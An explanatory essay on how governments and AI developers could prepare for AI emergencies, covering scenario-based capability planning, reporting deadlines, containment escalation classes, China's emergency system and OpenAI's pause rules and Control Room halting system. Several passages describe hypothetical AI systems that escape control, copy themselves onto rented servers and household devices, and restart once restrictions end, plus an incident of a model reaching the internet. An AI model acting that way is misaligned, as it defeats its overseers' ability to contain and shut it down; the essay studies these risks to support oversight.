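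One proposal is to prepare abilities that would help in many crises, instead of writing a plan for each event. Suppose officials can imagine 20 kinds of AI crisis and have no reason to think one is likelier than another. A plan written for one of them helps in one crisis out of 20. But if 15 of the 20 would require someone to order a data centre to cut off a customer, then giving an official that power helps in 15 out of 20, and nobody has to guess which crisis will happen. American nuclear plants bought portable pumps for the same reason, because the pumps would be useful in many kinds of emergency.

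### Robust decision making

RAND researchers developed robust decision making in the early 2000s for choices under deep uncertainty. Analysts start with a proposed plan, test it under many combinations of assumptions, and identify those in which it fails. They then change the plan to remove the worst failures and repeat the process until decision-makers can accept the failures that remain. Analysts don't have to agree on probabilities first, as they normally do before calculating the best policy.

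Suppose a group of AI agents is spreading through rented servers. The damage might double every 1, 3 or 12 hours, and the authorities might take 1, 6 or 24 hours to notice. They currently need another 12 hours after that to stop the agents. Planners count the response as a success if the damage grows less than 1,000-fold, so the authorities must notice and stop the agents in less than about ten doubling times. The table shows in how many of the nine combinations each plan succeeds.

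| Plan | Damage doubles every hour | Every 3 hours | Every 12 hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current arrangements | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 9 |
| Notice in a quarter of the time | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 9 |
| Stop the agents within one hour | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 8 of 9 |
| Both improvements | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |

A planner who looked only at the most likely case might assume that the damage doubles every 12 hours and that it takes 6 hours to notice. The damage would then grow less than threefold under current arrangements, so the planner would change nothing. The table gives good reason to adopt the one-hour stop, which fails only if the damage doubles every hour and nobody notices for a day.

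Planners can use that remaining failure as a signpost, which means they agree in advance to revise the plan if they observe it. For example, if agents in a sealed test began doubling every hour, the government would also pay for faster detection.

### From scenarios to abilities

In capability-based planning, a method from defence, planners start from a varied set of scenarios and work out what an organisation must be able to do in them. Mengesha and colleagues apply it to four threats from AI. They describe each threat with three yes-or-no questions and look for a scenario to match every combination of answers.

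| Threat | Questions that separate the scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is the AI capability in few hands? Is the harm tangible? Has AI begun to improve itself repeatedly? |
| Concentration of power | Does anyone intend the outcome? Is the actor authorised to use AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| Biological attack or accident | Does anyone intend the outcome? Is the actor authorised? Is the capability in few hands? |
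| Cyberattack or accident | Does anyone intend the outcome? Is the capability in few hands? Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three such questions give eight (2³) scenarios per threat. When several scenarios fit the same answers, the researchers prefer the most severe one. Four threats should give 32 scenarios, but the paper mentions 28 in one place and 29 in another.

A capability in this method is an action plus a target. "Contain" plus "deployment", for instance, means cutting off an AI system that is already in use. For each capability and scenario, a rater first answers three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

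- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Could a competent government put it together in time, without having prepared?
- Would the response fail without it?

The rater then scores how much the capability helps and how much its use harms others, each from 1 to 3. To keep ratings comparable, raters go through the scenario's timeline and stop at the first moment when the need exists, a government acting in good faith would know about it and agree to act, and the action could still reach its target.

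A government can then apply whichever decision rule suits its attitude to risk.

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No-regret | it helps at least partly and does no severe harm to others |
| Decisive only | it changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm to others |
| Do no harm | it helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | it helps at least partly and nothing could replace it |
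| Worst case | it is load-bearing and the scenario threatens human existence |

If a model were copying itself between servers, an order to shut down every data centre in the country might end the crisis and have no substitute, which would make it load-bearing. But it would fail the no-regret rule because it would also cut off hospitals and banks. An up-to-date list of whom to call at each cloud company would help less, but it would pass the no-regret rule because it harms nobody. A capability's score under a rule is the share of scenarios in which it satisfies that rule, with every scenario weighted equally.

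### What the pilot found

The researchers tried the method on 13 of their 65 capabilities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. If that holds in a larger study, a government could start on both before its ministers agree on how likely a disaster is or how cautious to be.

The capabilities ranked differently under the "decisive only" rule. Mobilising institutions met it in only 4% of scenarios, since good coordination helps in most crises but rarely ends them. Containing deployed systems met it in 32%, the highest share of any capability.

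Loss of control was the hardest threat to prepare for. Some of its scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, so a government that builds half the list may gain very little. If each of the 12 had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, all 12 would work only 28% of the time. At 99% each, all 12 would work 89% of the time.

Governments would also have to build most of the list in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a competent government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological threats (38%) and cyber threats (36%), where existing agencies could do more.

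These numbers are illustrative at best. The research team made the ratings itself, and nobody rated any capability more than twice, so there is little evidence on how much experts would disagree. A single rater would have to make 1,820 judgements to cover 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues tested language models as extra raters but say the models must first be checked against human experts.

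The agreement between the rules is also weaker evidence than it seems. All five require a capability to help at least partly, so one that raters consider useful in many scenarios will tend to do well under all of them. The matrix contains no prices, so it cannot show whether a government should spend its next $100 million on a joint command centre or on tools to contain a model.

### The parts of a usable plan

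A plan needs more than a list of abilities. If an unreleased model copied itself onto rented cloud servers, its developer would probably notice first, and the government would depend on the developer to report it. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare the reporting deadlines in several jurisdictions. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The European code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches.

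If damage doubled every six hours, it would grow 16-fold in 24 hours, 256-fold in 48 hours and about 4,000-fold in 72 hours. Reporting deadlines of this length help officials learn from incidents, but in an emergency that spreads this fast, officials would need a phone line that developers call immediately.

Somebody then has to be in charge. In 2026 the British government assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities, but Mengesha and colleagues could find no body responsible for working out, across departments, which ones an AI crisis would require. They recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis beforehand, which costs little. The person in charge also needs legal power to make a cloud company disconnect a customer and to make the developer explain what the model can do. Parliament could not pass such a law within hours, so it has to be in place before a crisis.

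Agreeing on a trigger in advance saves the time people would otherwise spend arguing about whether the situation is serious enough to act. AI developers' capability thresholds are such triggers, but outsiders have no reliable way to tell whether a model has crossed one, so a government that wanted to rely on them would need a way to check. Competition also weakens these triggers. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has made any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals.

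The remaining parts are easier to overlook. Officials need a way to reach cloud companies, foreign governments and the public without using the affected network, even if it is only a printed list of telephone numbers. They need tools to contain the model and a procedure for deciding when it is safe to reconnect the servers. They also need to have practised all of this together.

### Plans for loss of control

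The most detailed AI contingency plans deal with systems that escape human control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) summarises two RAND proposals from 2025. Somani and colleagues focus on whether organisations are ready and how they would coordinate, and Boudreaux and colleagues outline the institutions a government would need before it could respond. Gruetzemacher adds a scheme for what to switch off and in what order.

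The scheme treats accidents differently from AI systems that resist control. An accident, such as trading agents reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, ends when someone disconnects the systems involved. Circuit breakers work well here because they stop a system automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading leaves the safe range. An AI system that resists control would adapt to each measure, so Gruetzemacher recommends escalating steps that people take deliberately and keep in force until they have confirmed that the threat is gone.

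| Severity | Against an AI that resists | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system | Automatic kill switches, checkpoints where a person must approve |
| Class 1 | Network shutdowns, cutting off computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
| Class 2 | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

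Containing a hostile system would not remove it. It might have hidden copies of itself on household devices, along with a program that reads the news and restarts it once the restrictions end. In the worst case, the only safe option would be to replace the infected hardware. Other RAND work suggests building an AI to find and remove the escaped one, but that AI would probably need almost as much freedom as the system it was pursuing.

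Class 2 measures could interrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to prepare for the harm their own response would cause, for example by making food supplies more resilient. Leaders who know people could survive a shutdown are more likely to order one when it is necessary. Such preparations would also help after an ordinary cyberattack or a solar storm, so they are worth having even if no AI escapes.

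The proposed trigger is less convincing. Gruetzemacher suggests that a class of measures becomes justified when the damage already done is about as large as the damage the measures would cause. Suppose a shutdown costs $10 billion and the harm starts at $1 million and doubles every hour. The harm would reach $10 billion after about 13 hours, and a shutdown then would bring the total to $20 billion. A shutdown after one hour would have kept the total close to $10 billion, but it would have been a waste if the outbreak was about to die out by itself. The trigger should therefore depend on how fast the harm is growing, which responders can measure during the crisis but nobody can forecast years ahead.

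The scheme also leaves out detection and verification. Responders have to know whether they face an accident or an adversary before they can choose a column of the table, and in the first hours the two could look the same. Gruetzemacher acknowledges this gap and another in international coordination, which is needed because a model with copies in ten countries could survive even if nine of them responded perfectly.

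### China's emergency system

China has added AI risks to the emergency system it already uses for floods, industrial accidents and epidemics. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs of trouble, rescue and damage control, and rebuilding. In February 2025, the national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area that needs monitoring and prevention.

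In September 2025, a national standards committee, TC260, published a guide for providers of generative AI services. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommends that providers prepare before an emergency, monitor continuously, respond quickly and review their own performance afterwards.

Officials have used the four phases in real disasters, which is an advantage over the loss-of-control plans. But Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese AI rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security failures, and that the technical side of emergency preparedness still needs much work. They recommend that regulators require developers to test for catastrophic abilities and commit in advance to safeguards at set thresholds. A voluntary Chinese framework from July 2025 already has "yellow lines", which call for extra protection, and "red lines", which can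 halt a model's development or release.

TC260's guide addresses companies that provide a service. It is less clear who would have to act if a research model escaped before release, when much of the danger arises according to the loss-of-control plans.

### The OpenAI pause

OpenAI had to stop its research twice in 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a rule the company adopted after a two-week pause that summer. Monitoring software must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or evaluation. This is a good trigger because nobody has to prove that the danger is real before the work is paused.

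The second pause covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models and lasted from 20 September to 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. The condition for ending it was much vaguer than the August rule. OpenAI said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*), and it decided for itself when it was confident enough. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Such documents would at least give outsiders something to check.

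OpenAI has since described, in *Control Room*, a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output and halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the mechanism. Each time a job requests more output, the software checks whether the job still has permission. The delay comes from stored copies of old permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove it. If the control system breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the system is working again.

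The 35 seconds are only a small part of the possible response time. Under the August rule, an alert could take 30 minutes and the staff's decision another 30. Harm that doubled every ten minutes would grow about 67-fold before the output stopped. Cutting the 35 seconds to zero would reduce that only to 64-fold. If the monitor stopped the job as soon as it detected the problem, without waiting for staff, the harm would grow by only about 4%.

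OpenAI has moved in that direction for some cases. Its monitors can now pause a job directly when the risk is high enough. Work also stops automatically if they detect that a model in training has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

A system that stops everything when in doubt is suitable for research, where a false alarm wastes time and money. Such shutdowns would be harder to accept in a hospital or power grid that relied on the same models. Control Room also cannot reverse what a model has already done, or stop a copy running on somebody else's computers.

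### Kolt's algorithmic preparedness

Emergency plans depend on rules that lawmakers write in calmer times. Kolt (2024) discusses these rules in *Algorithmic Black Swans*. A black swan is Taleb's term for a rare event with extreme effects that nobody expected but that seems predictable afterwards. Kolt starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, governments could change it easily but do not know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive.

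"Algorithmic preparedness" is a set of five principles for regulators in this position. The principles are to try to anticipate large-scale harm, use several kinds of regulation that are unlikely to fail together, choose methods that still work as AI use grows, keep testing new methods, and give more weight to the worst outcomes when comparing costs and benefits.

Kolt illustrates the fourth principle, the most practical one, with a regulator that pays members of the public to find dangerous flaws in AI systems. The regulator offers randomly chosen groups different rewards to see which works best, then secretly plants flaws in several systems and checks whether anyone finds them. It learns how well its detection works without waiting for a disaster.

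Two of the other principles are in tension. Human inspectors cannot keep up with millions of automated decisions, so Kolt wants regulators to invest in automated oversight. But if regulators buy their monitoring software from the same few companies that build the models, one fault could disable both an AI system and the software monitoring it. To avoid this, regulators would need monitoring software from different suppliers, which costs more.

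Regulators who follow the last principle still have to set a budget, which depends on how much extra weight they give the worst outcomes. Economists could not agree on that weight for climate change.

### Encryption standards that were ready early

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. Although nobody knew when such a machine would exist, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a public competition for replacement encryption methods in 2016 and published the first three "post-quantum" standards in August 2024.

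The first serious test came from AI rather than quantum computers. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, so the two companies could respond by moving their planned switch to those standards up to the first half of 2027. Without the standards, they would have had to start looking for replacement algorithms, and the competition that produced the standards had taken eight years.

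This is good evidence for preparing an ability, in this case the ability to replace broken encryption, without a forecast of what will break it. Some luck was involved, because the AI models might have found a flaw in the new standards instead. In 2022, researchers broke SIKE, a candidate that had reached the fourth round of the competition, in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST has tried to limit this danger by choosing methods based on different kinds of mathematics, as Kolt's second principle recommends.

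A published standard also protects nobody until people install it. An attacker can store encrypted messages now and read them once the encryption can be broken. If data must stay secret for 20 years and an organisation needs five years to replace its encryption, the organisation has to start 25 years before anyone can break the old system. Timing therefore still matters in a plan that works whatever the cause, and an organisation that cannot estimate when its encryption will be breakable can only start early.

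### Biased scenarios, slow responses and abused powers

Planners who refuse to forecast can still introduce a forecast through the scenarios they choose. The US government based a national list of emergency capabilities on 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, and the resulting list was skewed towards terrorism. In the example of the spreading agents, leaving out the cases where damage doubles every hour would make faster detection and a faster stop look equally good, because each would succeed in all six remaining cases.

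Mengesha and colleagues reply that some bias is unavoidable, but that planners can make it visible by publishing the questions they used to generate the scenarios, so that anyone can point out a missing question. Mengesha and colleagues checked their own scenarios against five possible worlds the British government described for 2030. Every scenario fitted at least two of the worlds, but only 14% fitted the one in which AI progresses slowly, so their list of capabilities is mostly suited to rapid progress. Weighting the scenarios equally is also a judgement, because it gives more weight to threats with more scenarios.

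Abilities useful in every crisis may also be too slow for the worst ones. The pilot supports this concern, since coordination was rarely decisive. Circuit breakers are the obvious remedy, but they can trip by mistake. One that checks a system every hour and is wrong once in 10,000 checks would cause a false shutdown about every 14 months. A research laboratory could tolerate that but a national power grid could not, which is why Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for Class 2. There may be no good response to a very fast catastrophe that only a Class 2 measure could stop, so the effort has to go into prevention.

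Governments can abuse emergency powers. They already cut off the internet during protests and elections, and a minister who can switch off AI systems could switch off those of an opposition party or a newspaper. The pilot did not assess this risk because its raters assumed the government would act in good faith. That assumption is weakest in the scenarios about concentration of power, where the government may be the source of the threat.

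Lawmakers can limit the danger without making the power useless. They could let an official immediately disconnect a data centre for up to 24 hours, but require a judge's approval for anything longer and a public report afterwards. The "do no harm" rule is stricter, because it accepts only measures whose downsides are limited to the government's money and effort. It would exclude most shutdowns, so a government that followed it would have less protection against the worst cases. In the concentration-of-power scenarios, it would also make sense to give some of the powers to courts or the legislature.

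Finally, plans that nobody has practised tend to fail. According to Chatham House research cited by Mengesha and colleagues, governments built their networks of contacts during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the Covid-19 pandemic, rather than beforehand. Most countries still seem similarly unprepared for an AI crisis. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found particularly clear gaps in emergency response, reviews after incidents and cross-border exercises. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment used only public information, so it would have missed any secret plans, but cloud companies could not practise plans they did not know about.

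Financial regulators have begun to hold AI drills, and other authorities could copy them. But if everyone knows the scenario beforehand, staff will memorise their responses to it. Organisers could instead pick a scenario at random from a collection on the morning of the exercise and tell some of the key people to stay at home. They would also have to keep the collection up to date. The American scenarios, which focused heavily on terrorism, dated from the mid-2000s and kept shaping the country's list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.
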